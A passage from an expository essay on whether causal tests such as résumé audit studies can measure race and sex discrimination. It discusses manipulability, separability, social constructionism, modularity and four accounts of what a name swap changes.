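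### Practice, identity and separability

The practical worry comes from the statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland, whose slogan was "no causation without manipulation". In their framework, a cause is a treatment, such as a drug, that an experimenter could give to a unit, such as a patient, or withhold. The effect of the treatment is the difference between the same unit's outcomes with and without it. Nobody can make Clara a man on the morning of the committee's meeting, and Holland concluded in 1986 that attributes like sex cannot be causes in an experiment.

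Heckman replied that Holland had confused a difficulty in measuring an effect with a difficulty in defining it. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, makes a similar argument. It would be unethical for researchers to force people to smoke, but we know what that experiment would look like, and smoking causes cancer whether or not anyone runs it.

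The experiment is harder to describe for race. Weinberger discusses one that the philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi imagined, in which scientists alter a fetus's genes so that the child is born a different race. Even if this made sense, it would be the wrong experiment for a woman who lost out on a job last week, because it would change her whole life, and in that other life she would probably never have applied. Kohler-Hausmann compares the problem to asking how Hillary Clinton's inauguration in January 2017 would have affected the number of people using the Washington Metro. We can't change who was inaugurated without also changing the past, because the election would have had to go differently.

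Holland also raises the worry about identity, writing that a unit whose attribute changes will "no longer be the same unit". If being a woman is essential to who Clara is, no man in any imagined situation is Clara. Weinberger thinks this doesn't matter, because if a person's race could vary independently of their other properties, we could find out what race causes even if the result were a different person. Mossé and colleagues point out that a smoker might have been a very different person without cigarettes, and we can still often infer from similar people who don't smoke that smoking made the smoker ill. Besides, most tests of discrimination compare different people, such as Clara and Mike, and don't require that Clara herself could have been a man.

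Separability is the serious problem, and Weinberger explains why with a drug trial. Suppose patients who take a drug recover more often than those who don't. Either the drug cures them, or the people who take it would have recovered anyway. Assigning the drug at random distinguishes these explanations because the drug then varies independently of everything else about the patients. Randomly assigning names to résumés works the same way. But if nobody could vary a property, even in thought, without varying everything else about a person, we could not distinguish the claim that the property causes an outcome from the claim that it is only evidence of the outcome. If sex were like that, "the university refused Clara because she is a woman" would mean no more than "the university refuses people like Clara".

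Sex can influence a person's record and still be separable from it. In the toy model, Clara has six fewer papers because she is a woman, but we can still describe a man with 12 papers, such as Mike. A problem arises if some of the features the tester holds fixed are part of what it *is* to be a woman.

### Eddie Murphy and the island of Royals

Kohler-Hausmann argues that race is inseparable in this way. Her title refers to a 1984 *Saturday Night Live* sketch in which Eddie Murphy makes himself up as a white man and explores New York. A shop gives him a free newspaper. A party starts on a bus when the last Black passenger gets off. A banker lends him $50,000 although he has no collateral, credit or identification. The sketch looks like an audit study with a perfect match, since the same man plays both applicants.

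Kohler-Hausmann accepts that the shop would have charged Murphy without the make-up, and that this is discrimination, but she denies that the counterfactual is what makes it discrimination. Suppose a shopkeeper charged only people with freckles. A freckled customer would also have got a free newspaper without the freckles, but we would think the shopkeeper eccentric or mean, not that the country needed a constitutional amendment. Since the two counterfactuals have the same form, the moral difference must come from what race is.

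Her account of race is a form of *social constructionism*. On this view, races are social divisions rather than natural biological ones. Slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation created them and turned certain physical features into signs of a person's place in society. Race is therefore a social status, and skin colour is one of the signs by which people recognise it.

She illustrates this with an imaginary island. Its upper class, the Royals, wear purple capes, carry sticks and hold the best jobs. Everyone else steps off the sidewalk when a Royal approaches. A visiting anthropologist could try the standard comparison by removing the cape and stick, changing nothing else, and watching whether people still step aside. If they stopped, the anthropologist would be wrong to conclude that the islanders react to capes, because without the cape they no longer think they are meeting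 a Royal. The anthropologist has to know what being a Royal means there to recognise stepping aside as debasement rather than a sensible way to share a narrow sidewalk.

"Debasement," like "cowardice" and "brutality," is what the philosopher Bernard Williams called a *thick* ethical concept, one that both describes and evaluates an action. "Bad" is a thin concept, because it barely describes the action. Kohler-Hausmann thinks discrimination is a thick concept. She defines it as an action or practice that acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. Applying this definition requires an account of what the category consists of and a moral theory of how people should be treated given what the category is, and she deliberately supplies neither.

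Her argument amounts to a dilemma. If race is only a visible trait, a tester can change it alone, but then it is hard to explain why treating people differently because of race is worse than treating them differently because of freckles. If race is a social status, the wrong is easier to explain, but the tester can't change the status alone because it affects the meaning of everything else about a person.

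Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of two applicants who each list a high-school diploma. Segregation and neglect have left Black neighbourhoods in most big American cities with worse schools on average, so an employer may think the same diploma is worth less if the applicant is Black. A researcher could give the Black applicant a diploma from a well-known and mostly white school, but the employer may then make other assumptions. To remove them all, the researcher would in effect have to tell the employer in a note that nothing people associate with race is true of this applicant. The study would then detect only a dislike of skin colour, and she sees no reason for a state to build a body of law against that.

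The diploma example shows that identical credentials can mean different things to an employer depending on the applicant's race. But discounting a diploma because the applicant is Black is the kind of discrimination a résumé study is meant to detect. The example is therefore a good reason not to describe the result as the effect of race apart from everything associated with it, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the study found discrimination.

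### Why a part cannot be an effect

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, turn this into an objection to causal graphs. They discuss graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted 44 per cent of the men who applied and 35 per cent of the women. The gap arose because women applied more often to the competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. Pearl's graph of the case is like the one for the tenure committee, with choice of department in place of papers and an arrow directly from sex to admission. To calculate the controlled direct effect, we imagine that everyone applies to, say, mathematics, and change only the sex on the application form.

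The calculation assumes *modularity*, which means that we can change each variable in a model without changing any other, except through its effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex and choice of department are modular, because they think the relation between them is partly *constitutive*. In a constitutive relation, one thing is part of what makes up another. For example, two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule rather than cause it, and if a chemist removes one of the hydrogen atoms, what remains is no longer water.

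The main example is Catholicism. Sunday Mass, the resurrection of Christ and the infallibility of the Pope are part of what Catholicism is, not causes or effects of it. Suppose a researcher draws an arrow from "Catholic" to "Sunday Mass" and then imagines an intervention that sends all Catholics to a synagogue on Saturdays instead. If the model were modular, Catholicism would stay unchanged and keep all its other effects. It seems more accurate to say that it would have become a different religion.

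Mossé and colleagues illustrate the problem with colours. Suppose someone has trained a bird to peck at red objects. We can paint a crimson block blue and see whether the bird still pecks, because the paint affects the pecking only through the colour. Colour and pecking are therefore modular. But we can't change the block from red to blue and keep it crimson. If a model had an arrow from colour to shade, we could write do(colour = blue, shade = crimson), but the formula wouldn't describe any possible change to the block.

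The same thing would happen in the tenure model if we replaced sex with "prolific", defined as having at least 15 papers. To find the controlled direct effect of being prolific at Clara's record, we would need a prolific candidate with 12 papers. The definition makes such a candidate impossible, so one of the effect's two terms would be undefined, and so would the effect.

Mossé and colleagues set out the critics' argument as a series of premises. Here is a slightly expanded version, applied to Clara:

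1. The university directly discriminates against Clara only if her sex causes it to treat her worse.
2. Sex can be a cause in a causal model only if we can change it independently of the model's other variables, apart from its effects.
3. Sex is a social status that partly consists of other features in the model.
4. We can't change a status independently of the features it consists of.
5. So the model can't show whether the university directly discriminated against Clara.

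Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject the first premise, at least if "causes" is meant in the causal modellers' sense, rather than conclude that discrimination is a myth.

The fourth premise looks doubtful. It is true of colours because anything crimson must be red, but a person can have a social status without having every feature typical of it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves say that plenty of Catholics don't go to Mass, and that it would be easy to tell an employer about one. Many women apply to study mathematics, and a woman with 18 papers is no less a woman than Clara.

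They reply that the problem lies in the category, not the individual. Mathematics remains what they call a "male-y thing" no matter what one woman chooses to study. If men and women applied to mathematics departments in equal numbers, being a woman would mean something different. They doubt that how a university would treat women in that world tells us whether it discriminates in ours.

This is a good objection to imagining large social changes while assuming that everything else stays the same, but it is much weaker against a test that changes one application. One fictitious résumé does not alter what it means to be a woman or to be Black. Mossé and colleagues similarly argue that an audit that sent a huge number of applications from men called Jamal to employers in one city might change what recruiters associate with the name, but that most audits are small enough for researchers to ignore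 this effect.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also make a moral argument. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and may be wrong, but it is not the kind of wrong that discrimination law addresses. It would become that kind if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and towards the humanities. So the social patterns that modellers call the *indirect* effects of sex help to explain why its *direct* effect matters morally.

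That seems right, but we can still measure the direct effect. We can find out whether the officer counts earlobes against people before we decide how serious a wrong that is.

### What "if Nora had not been Latina" leaves open

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, extend the objection to any counterfactual about a social category. Their example is "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." They argue that we have to say what race is before we can judge whether this is true. Race might be biological descent from people in a certain region or a status created by society, and some philosophers deny that races exist. We also need a standard for deciding which imagined situations are similar enough to the real one, and a reason for holding some facts about Nora fixed and not others.

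Choosing a standard of similarity is difficult even when the subject isn't a social category. Kasirzadeh and Smart mention an old puzzle about the sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button, then there would have been a nuclear holocaust." The sentence seems true, but judging by overall similarity gives the wrong answer, because a world in which the button failed to work would be much more like ours than one that had been through a nuclear war.

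Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) shows how the choice arises for race. Jamal is a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. His white counterpart, Greg, could be

- a student at the same school with the same 3.7
- a student at the same school with 3.9, which allows for the gap between Black and white students there
- a student at a mostly white school nearby with 3.82, which allows for the national gap.

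The gaps are equally factual, so we can't use facts about grades to decide which Greg to use. Phenomenal World concludes that our moral judgments shape the causal graph, not the other way round, but accepts that thinking about causes can help clarify those judgments.

Kasirzadeh and Smart are too quick to suggest that perhaps only the biological view of race, which they consider scientifically outdated, allows the kind of change that a counterfactual test requires. Somebody who thinks races don't exist can still ask what would have happened if the admissions office had not taken Nora for a Latina. Kasirzadeh and Smart also make a common mistake about Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness when they say that it holds everything except the protected attribute fixed.

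Their practical advice is more convincing. They list ten kinds of assumptions and choices that an algorithm's designers should state and defend before relying on such a counterfactual. A sentence that leaves something unspecified still has meaning, and people can often fill in what is missing. Courts do this whenever they decide which differences between two employees are material.

### How far the objection reaches

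How much the modularity argument threatens the idealized comparison depends on how much of a person's life is part of their race or sex. Mossé and colleagues distinguish two kinds of social constructionism about race. On the *thin* view, a person's race depends only on appearance and ancestry, though social history explains why those features matter so much. On the *thick* view, race consists partly of social facts. The philosopher Paul Taylor, for example, includes the conditions of employment, insurance and housing that go with a certain appearance and ancestry. Charles Mills lists seven criteria, including culture, experience and how people identify themselves.

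If the thin view is correct, an applicant's degree and work history are not part of their race, even if race has influenced both. A tester can then change race while holding the degree and work history fixed, without contradiction. The objection would apply only to tests that try to change race while holding appearance and ancestry fixed.

People who pass as members of another race are difficult cases for the thin view, as are people whose racial classification changes when they move. The thick view, by contrast, seems to include too much in race, since a white student does not become Black by attending a historically Black university. Mossé and colleagues reply that a university can be part of what makes up race even though changing university doesn't always change a person's race. This is a reasonable defence of the thick view, but it weakens the modularity argument. If the university can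 vary while race stays the same, the two are not related as shade is to colour, and we can at least describe two students of different races at the same university.

Weinberger replies to the critics without choosing between thick and thin. He argues that a category can be a social creation and still affect a particular decision. Suppose the anthropologist gives a non-Royal a cape and a stick, and other non-Royals step aside. She has learned that people on this island treat Royals and non-Royals differently on sidewalks, so this was the right experiment if she was unsure whether they did. She still doesn't know why Royals are privileged or whether they ought to be.

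Kohler-Hausmann could answer that the anthropologist had to know already that capes are a sign of royalty. That is true, just as Bertrand and Mullainathan had to know which names people associate with which race. But knowing what a sign means is not the same as knowing how a given employer will respond to it. (Whether such an experiment changes race itself, a part of it, a signal of it or only someone's perception of it is a separate question.)

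Weinberger accepts that the approach can fail. If an employer rejects a Black applicant for telling an "inappropriate" joke in an interview, the applicant's race may have affected whether the employer found the joke inappropriate. When race can affect how almost everything a person does is interpreted, a tester may be unable to say what to change and what to hold fixed. He therefore treats separability as a matter of degree, with written applications among the easier cases.

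He also points out that a complaint of racial discrimination loses much of its force if the person would have been treated the same way anyway. If the shop in the sketch had charged Murphy for the newspaper even when he looked white, no account of the history or meaning of race in America would support the accusation that it charged him because he was Black. The committee with two rules, each sufficient to exclude Clara, is an exception for individual results.

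The comparison may not be enough by itself to establish wrongful discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann cites the lawsuit over admissions at Harvard, in which the plaintiffs' expert considered an Asian American man who did not come from a disadvantaged background and had a 25 per cent chance of admission. The expert calculated that his chance would have been more than 36 per cent if Harvard had treated him as white, and more than 95 per cent if it had treated him as African American. Two people could accept these figures and disagree about whether they showed wrongful discrimination, because they disagreed about affirmative action. The critics are therefore right that a counterfactual difference does not settle the moral question, though it can still matter to the answer.

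Weinberger's most practical complaint is that the critics leave the law without a test for discrimination. In typical cases, an employer may reject an applicant because he dislikes her. A court therefore has to determine whether he rejected her out of dislike or because of her race, and it is hard to see how it could do so without asking whether her race made a difference.

Kohler-Hausmann acknowledges that she has no new legal formula or method for detecting discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose *constitutive diagrams*, which would show how social practices make up a category and how its meaning might change if those practices changed. Such diagrams could help a legislature decide which categories to protect, but they seem much less useful to a judge deciding whether a particular committee held a woman's sex against her.

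### Tests with declared assumptions

The critics would keep the tests. Kohler-Hausmann writes that researchers can still use audit studies and statistical analyses of past decisions to look for discrimination. In her view, people find a résumé study persuasive because they already believe that Black and white applicants with matching résumés deserve the same response, and the study shows that they don't get it. Calling this discrimination relies on that moral belief and on a view of what race is. She wants researchers and courts to state both openly instead of presenting the result as a neutral measurement.

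She gives an example of what can happen when a court treats the choice of comparator as a technical matter. The US Drug Enforcement Administration had set up fake opportunities to rob drug dealers and arrested the people who took part. None of the 95 defendants in 18 such cases in New York was white. In 2015 a judge refused to make the government disclose how it had chosen its targets. One reason was that the defendants could not identify a white person with a suitable criminal record who had told an informant about robbing drug dealers but had not been targeted.

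Kohler-Hausmann is not a neutral observer, because she submitted an expert report in the case. The judge also had a more ordinary reason, which was that other conspirators, not an informant, had brought in 76 of the 95. Even so, the judge had to decide how closely a white comparator must resemble the defendants. That depends partly on what the agents may fairly use to select people, a moral and legal question that can't be settled by looking for a better match.

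In the tenure case, the tester could briefly declare the assumptions that the university may reward papers, that it need not make allowance for papers lost to motherhood, and that it should therefore treat a woman with 12 papers the same as a man with 12 papers. Someone who thinks the university should make that allowance can accept every figure in the test and still deny that the test clears the university of discrimination.

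## What a test changes if it does not change race itself

When Bertrand and Mullainathan changed the name on a fictitious applicant's résumé from Emily to Lakisha, they did not change anyone's race. Yet most people take the drop in callbacks as evidence about race rather than about names. Whether they are right depends on what the swap changed.

There are four main answers. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, hold that the swap changes what the employer believes about the applicant's race. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, hold that it changes one of the elements of race. Weinberger thinks it changes a signal of race. Mossé and colleagues think it changes race after all, because race is a summary of many features and a name can be one of them.

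| Account | What the swap changes | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The employer's belief about the applicant's race | Whatever was settled before the employer formed that belief |
| Components | The name, as one element of race | The other elements of race |
| Signals | The sign from which employers infer race | The applicant's race and the rest of the résumé |
| Abstraction | Race, through one of the features that make it up | The rest of the résumé, even the parts that also belong to race |

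The accounts agree on the number of callbacks but differ on which other experiments would test the same thing and on who counts as a victim of racial discrimination.

### The employer's belief

Rubin was one of the statisticians behind the slogan "no causation without manipulation", which makes it hard to treat race as a cause, because nobody can change an applicant's race for an experiment. The account he developed with James Greiner is partly an answer to this problem. An experimenter can use a name, a photograph or an accent to change what an employer believes about the applicant's race, so the experiment is done to the employer rather than the applicant.

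This also helps researchers decide what to hold fixed. If race starts to affect people at conception, almost everything about an adult applicant may be a consequence of it, and controlling for consequences can mislead. An employer's perception of the applicant's race begins much later and cannot have caused anything she did before then, so researchers can safely hold those things fixed.

Greiner's *Timing Is Everything* adds that this works only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker for whatever happened before that moment. The law usually excuses an employer for the bad schools its applicants attended. It may be less likely to excuse a university that spends less on women's sports because its female students are less interested in them. Earlier stereotypes probably shaped those students' interests, and we might want the university to counteract the stereotypes instead of taking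 the interests as given.

The timing rule gives different answers for Clara depending on who we think made the tenure decision. The university perceived her sex when it hired her, years before that decision, and she presumably wrote many of her 12 papers after she was hired. If the decision-maker is the university, a researcher can't assume that those papers were independent of its perception. If the decision-maker is a committee that had never heard of her, the researcher can hold all 12 fixed.

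Swapping a name also doesn't always change an employer's belief about the applicant's race, because some employers won't notice the name or won't connect it with a race. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, distinguishes the effect of encountering a racial cue from the effect of the belief it produces. *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research* stresses the need to measure the racial "first stage", which is how much a cue changes the race that people perceive.

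Suppose 85 per cent of employers think an applicant with a Black name is Black, and 5 per cent think so when the name is white. The swap then changes the belief of 80 per cent of employers. If it affects callbacks only by changing that belief, and never changes it in the opposite direction, the gap of 3.2 percentage points in the résumé study implies an effect of

3.2 / 0.80 = 4 points

among the employers whose belief changed. The calculation goes wrong if the name also influences employers in some other way, for instance by sounding working-class to people who draw no conclusion about race.

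One of Weinberger's two objections to the perception account is that it requires us to specify who perceived the applicant's race and when. If a hiring committee rejects Black applicants more often than other applicants with equal résumés, we can call that discrimination without knowing how many people sit on the committee or when each of them noticed an applicant's name.

The other concerns causal graphs. Race may affect hiring directly, and also through qualifications, because earlier discrimination kept some applicants from acquiring them. We can't replace "race" with "the employer's perception of race" in such a graph, because today's employer had nothing to do with how the applicant did at school. Weinberger accepts that perceptions of race may explain the missing qualifications, but these are other people's perceptions, not the employer's.

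Neither complaint weakens the perception account of a résumé study much, because such a study concerns one decision by one employer. But the complaints do show that perception can't replace race in every role it has in a causal model.

### Witches, muggles and arrest records

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that researchers talk about changing a decision-maker's perception of race while leaving other perceptions alone, but rarely explain what a perception of race contains.

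An imagined society divides people into witches and muggles, who have no magic. People believe that witches fly on brooms and have occult powers. They treat warts and pointy hats as signs of a witch, but the official test (from a Monty Python film) is whether someone weighs less than a duck. Ursula, a visiting anthropologist, wants to know how people react to witches. She shows them a woman who has either warts and a pointy hat or no warts and a flat hat. In both cases the woman moves her lips and waves a small stick, and Ursula records who screams.

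Whether Ursula has held the woman's behaviour fixed depends on what perceiving a witch involves. If it only means believing that the woman weighs less than a duck, then Ursula has held it fixed, because everyone sees a woman waving a stick and viewers differ only in what they believe about her weight. But the hat probably brings to mind everything that people there associate with witches. In that case some viewers see a witch casting a spell with a wand, and the others see a woman moving a branch about and talking to herself. They perceive different acts even though the movements are identical.

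Ursula can investigate which description is right by studying what people in that society believe, without believing in witches herself. Similarly, researchers can study how people perceive race while rejecting the popular idea that races are natural divisions.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that perceptions of race are *thick*. A thick perception combines a belief about someone's skin colour or ancestry with associations and expectations that affect how the perceiver interprets everything else about the person. A thin perception would consist of the belief alone. They cite Kunda and Thagard (1996) for the finding that people are more likely to see a push as violent if they think the person pushing is Black. Other features of a person also affect how people perceive his race. Freeman and colleagues (2011) found that people were more likely to classify someone as white if he wore high-status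 clothes and as Black if he wore low-status ones. Other research shows that distinctively Black names lead people to form beliefs about social class and criminal records.

Now take the prosecutor who reads a file and decides whether to bring charges. Researchers usually write the average effect of perceived race as

E[Y(b, x) − Y(w, x)]

where Y is the decision, b and w mean that the prosecutor thinks the suspect is Black or white, and x is the rest of the file. Suppose x is "no earlier arrests". The comma suggests that the prosecutor has two separate perceptions, one of the suspect's race and one of a clean record. But if the prosecutor believes that Black people run a higher risk of arrest, a clean record is surprising for the Black suspect and ordinary for the white one. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore prefer to write

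E[Y(b bx) − Y(w wx)]

where bx means a Black person's clean record and wx a white person's. They leave out the comma on purpose, to show that the prosecutor takes in the whole situation at once. They also object to saying that race and record "interact". We wouldn't explain the effect of reading the word "effect" as an interaction between the letter "e" and the letters "ffect".

The same thing happens with places as with records. If both files say that the arrest took place in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the prosecutor expects to find the Black suspect there and is surprised to find the white one. Matching the location therefore makes the suspects differ in how unusual their presence there seems to the prosecutor.

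Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors charged Black and white suspects at similar rates when their files were similar. They concluded that perceived race had little effect on charging in the place they studied, setting aside any earlier discrimination by the police. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that earlier discrimination can't be set aside so easily, because it has helped to create the associations that a prosecutor brings to the file, as well as affecting who gets arrested.

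They think many researchers are trying to measure both the effect of perceiving race and disparate treatment, and that these aims can conflict. If beliefs about criminal records are part of perceiving someone as Black, a researcher who wants to measure the whole effect should let those beliefs vary. A researcher who holds those beliefs fixed is probably assuming that people with equal records deserve equal treatment, which is a moral assumption, though it may be a good one. Suppose that, among suspects with the same number of arrests, prosecutors charged white suspects more often than Black suspects. Someone who thinks it is acceptable for prosecutors to allow for police arresting Black people too readily would not call this discrimination against white suspects.

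The psychological part of this argument is convincing, but name swaps can still be interpreted. We know that race changes how people see a push because researchers can compare viewers' reactions to the same push when the person pushing is of a different race. They hold the push fixed and let the viewer's impression of it vary. A résumé study likewise holds the words on the page fixed and lets the employer's interpretation vary.

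So the perception account holds if we specify carefully what stays fixed, but we can't assume that a test isolates the belief that an applicant is Black from all the beliefs that come with it. Leavitt similarly concludes that a name may change perceived race and other perceptions together, and that the result is still a well-defined causal effect. For anyone who thinks race consists partly of those associations, it may even be the effect that matters most.

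### One stick from the bundle

Sen and Wasow start from race itself, not from what people perceive. They compare race to a bundle of sticks, with separate elements, some of which can be changed even if the whole cannot. They propose two kinds of study. In one, researchers expose people to a racial cue, as résumé studies do. In the other, they compare members of the same racial group who differ in one element, such as skin tone, so nobody has to imagine a change of race.

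*Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, a later lecture (Wasow and Sen, 2025), advises choosing an element that is relevant to the research question, possible to change, part of what constitutes race, and closely correlated with it. Some surnames are very closely correlated with race. In the lecture's figures, about 90 per cent of people called Washington are Black, and 98 per cent of people called Yoder are white.

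Like the perception account, the components account reduces the problem of controlling for consequences, because a person acquires many of the elements long after conception. Another advantage is that it allows the elements to matter differently in different places. According to research that Wasow and Sen quote, skin tone explains more economic variation than racial or ethnic category does in Haiti, where most people identify as Black, while the categories matter more in Guatemala.

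Weinberger objects that the account doesn't explain why researchers choose the names they do. Changing Emily to Anne also changes the name and leaves every other stick alone, but nobody would call that a test of racial discrimination. Bertrand and Mullainathan changed names in a way that gave employers different information about race. That makes the name a proxy for race, and a proxy is not part of what it stands for, just as a thermometer reading is not part of a fever.

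The advice to choose elements that correlate with race is a partial answer. It rules out comparing Emily with Anne, since those names differ little in how strongly they correlate with race. But Bertrand and Mullainathan dropped Maurice and Jerome, which do correlate with race, because a name was useful to them only if employers would take it as a sign of race. We can't learn whether employers would do so from the idea of a component.

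Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, liked Sen and Wasow's idea but had a related worry. If race depends on the social situation, these experiments may change the conditions in which people encounter and understand race, rather than race itself or the sticks that make it up.

The account works better when the element matters in its own right. The language model OLMo 2, for example, responded to African American English without inferring that the user was Black. Its behaviour is more easily described as worse or better treatment because of one stick in the bundle than as a response to perceived race or to a signal of race. It is less clear whether we should call this direct discrimination, since a white user who wrote in the same dialect would presumably get the same answers.

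### The forged painting

Weinberger's own account uses three variables: the category C (race), the signal S (the name) and the outcome Y (a callback). The signal normally tracks the category, so if the category had been different, the signal would have been too. Without changing a Black applicant's race, the experimenter gives her the sort of name she would plausibly have had if she were white and sees whether the employer responds differently.

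He compares this with finding out whether a painting sold for a high price because it was genuine. We can't turn an original into a forgery, but we can tell buyers that it is a forgery and see what they offer. If the offers collapse, they were paying for authenticity. The high value people place on originals is a social fact, since a good forgery may look almost the same. But authenticity is more than what the certificate says, and buyers care about the certificate because they care who painted the picture.

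Weinberger thinks race is similar. Society creates the category and gives it importance, but people treat it as something a person has whether or not a given employer detects it. Employers care about names as evidence of race.

An *ordinary* intervention, by contrast, cuts the link between what it changes and the usual causes of that thing. In a randomised drug trial, researchers can therefore attribute any difference in recovery to the drug itself, not to whatever usually leads people to take it. Likewise, when researchers assign names at random, the name Lakisha carries no information about race within the experiment. An employer who knew about the random assignment would have no reason to infer anything from the name.

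The name swap therefore depends on a link that holds outside the experiment and that employers assume still holds inside it. The experimenter has to choose the two names that the two values of the category would have produced. We then attribute the difference

P(callback | do(S = white name)) − P(callback | do(S = Black name))

to race, not to the sound of the names. The formula is the same as for an ordinary intervention on the name, but the choice of names and the conclusion are different. If race could affect callbacks only through the name, this would be the total effect of race on callbacks. In reality race may also affect an applicant's qualifications, so the difference measures only the part of the effect that runs through the signal.

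The view that a test changes the signal of race explains why swapping Emily for Anne is useless, since both names signal the same race. It also covers the day and night test for police stops, which the other accounts have trouble explaining because nobody changes any feature of the driver. What changes is whether the police officer can see the signal, because darkness hides it.

On Weinberger's view, different signals could in principle measure the same effect, as long as they capture everything on the relevant path. Tonneau and colleagues got conflicting results from different cues, which shows how much this condition matters in practice.

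The signals account has trouble with cases where an employer is mistaken about someone's race. Suppose an employer rejects a white man called Jamal because he thinks Jamal is Black. Weinberger acknowledges that on one version of his view, which requires the employer's perception to be accurate, this is not racial discrimination. He regards such cases as unusual and thinks a model of discrimination can leave them out.

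That is reasonable for a social scientist who wants to describe how discrimination normally works, but it is a poor rule for deciding who may complain. The employer treated Jamal exactly as he treats Black applicants, and for the same reason. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite the legal scholars Angela Onwuachi-Willig and Mario Barnes, who argue that the wrong is responding to the social meaning of race, whatever the victim's actual race. British law also protects people whom an employer wrongly believes to have a protected characteristic. The perception account handles these cases much better.

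Another difficulty arises when the list of signals has no obvious end. After the first presidential debate of 2016, some academics staged a play to find out whether viewers had judged Hillary Clinton more harshly because she was a woman. A man performed Clinton's part and a woman performed Donald Trump's, copying their words and gestures. But many in the audience liked the male Clinton less. They wondered why he smiled so much, and some found him effeminate.

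It would be hasty to conclude that sexism had not hurt Clinton. People react differently to a smiling man and a smiling woman, so perhaps the actor should have smiled less. By the same reasoning, perhaps he should also have stood, gestured and spoken differently. But if we adjust everything that people interpret in light of gender, we are comparing two different politicians and no longer learn how Clinton's gender affected her. Weinberger accepts that the causal question may have no clear answer in such a case. He also admits that his account can't separate race from class, because an experimenter needs some view of how they differ before choosing a signal.

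### One bird, two models

Mossé and colleagues doubt that any of these accounts answers the modularity argument, which says that we can't change race while holding fixed the features it consists of. Replacing race with perceived race leaves the same problem, because perceiving someone's race may be just as hard to separate from perceiving their name and education. Calling names signals avoids the problem only if everything else that might be part of race, such as education and social position, is also just a signal. Race would then consist only of appearance and ancestry, which is the thin view that the critics reject. Mossé and colleagues are more sympathetic to the bundle of sticks, and they present their own account as a formal development of it that adds a precise rule for getting from the sticks to the bundle.

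Their solution is to stop putting race and its constituents in the same causal model. We can describe the bird that pecks at anything red with a detailed model, in which the exact shade causes the pecking, or a simpler one, in which the broad colour does. An *alignment* is a rule that translates the detailed model into the simpler one. Here it turns crimson and scarlet into "red", and cyan and turquoise into "blue".

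Not every translation is a good one. A good alignment is *causally consistent*, which means that we get the same result whether we make a change in the detailed model and then translate, or translate first and make the change in the simpler model. For the bird, we can check this in two ways:

- Change the shade from crimson to cyan. The bird stops pecking. Now translate: the colour is blue and the bird isn't pecking.
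- Translate crimson into red. Now change the colour from red to blue. The bird stops pecking.

The results match, and they would match for every other pair of shades. A more selective bird might peck only at crimson. Painting a crimson block cyan would stop it pecking, but painting a scarlet block cyan would make no difference, because it wasn't pecking at the scarlet block. Both changes are "from red to blue", but they have different effects, so "red" is a bad summary for this bird.

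Putting a block's colour and its shade in separate models avoids this problem, because nobody then has to change the colour while keeping the shade the same. Each model only has to be modular by itself.

For the résumé study, the detailed model contains all of a person's features, including appearance, ancestry, name, education, family history and age. Mossé and colleagues translate it in two ways. One alignment uses some of those features to determine the person's race, according to whatever theory of race we accept, and ignores others, such as age. The other keeps only the features on the résumé. This loses nothing that affects the callback, provided that the employer sees only the résumé.

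Many different people could have sent any given résumé. Most of those who could have sent Greg's are white, and most of those who could have sent Jamal's are Black. If both alignments are causally consistent, then

P(callback | do(white)) − P(callback | do(Black)) = P(callback | do(Greg's résumé)) − P(callback | do(Jamal's résumé))

The left side is the effect of race we want to know, and the right side is what the experiment measures. On this account, the test does change race, in the same sense that painting a crimson block cyan changes its colour.

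With two models, a researcher can also hold a feature fixed without denying that it is part of race. The researcher can accept that attending Howard University has a racial meaning and still compare Black and white graduates of the same university. If every feature is in one model, giving Greg and Jamal the same university implies that the university a person attends is separate from race.

The framework separates changing which category a person belongs to from changing the category itself, two things that are easy to confuse. Mossé and colleagues borrow the example of Oona, who may not watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. We can ask whether her parents would have let her watch it if she were an adult, which changes her membership, or if society had a different idea of childhood, which changes the category. A résumé study is about membership. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann instead change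 what the category of women means when they imagine a world in which equal numbers of men and women apply to study mathematics.

### Does race have one effect?

The equation for Greg and Jamal holds only if the alignments are causally consistent, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are. Mossé and colleagues point out that changing "Harvard" to "Howard" on a résumé, like changing "Greg" to "Jamal", would usually change which race most of its possible senders belong to. But the two changes may affect callbacks differently, just as different changes from red to blue affect the fussy bird differently.

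Mossé and colleagues allow approximate consistency, which requires the average effect of the changes to be close to almost all of the individual effects. Suppose that changing the name lowers an applicant's callback rate by 3 points, changing the university lowers it by 1 and changing the dialect of the cover letter lowers it by 8. The average drop is 4 points, which describes the effect of the name fairly well, that of the university poorly and that of the dialect very poorly. Someone has to decide how close the effects must be to the average and how much weight to give each change. Mossé and colleagues say that these decisions depend partly on what we think makes discrimination wrong.

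The framework doesn't separate race from class either. The people who could have sent Jamal's résumé may be poorer on average than those who could have sent Greg's. We can count class as part of race or hope that employers ignore it, but an alignment only records which option we chose.

Mossé and colleagues leave open whether any plausible alignment is even approximately consistent across contexts, which they regard as largely an empirical question. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* is more skeptical, arguing that race often violates the conditions for inferring causation, so it is reasonable to suspend judgment about whether race is a cause.

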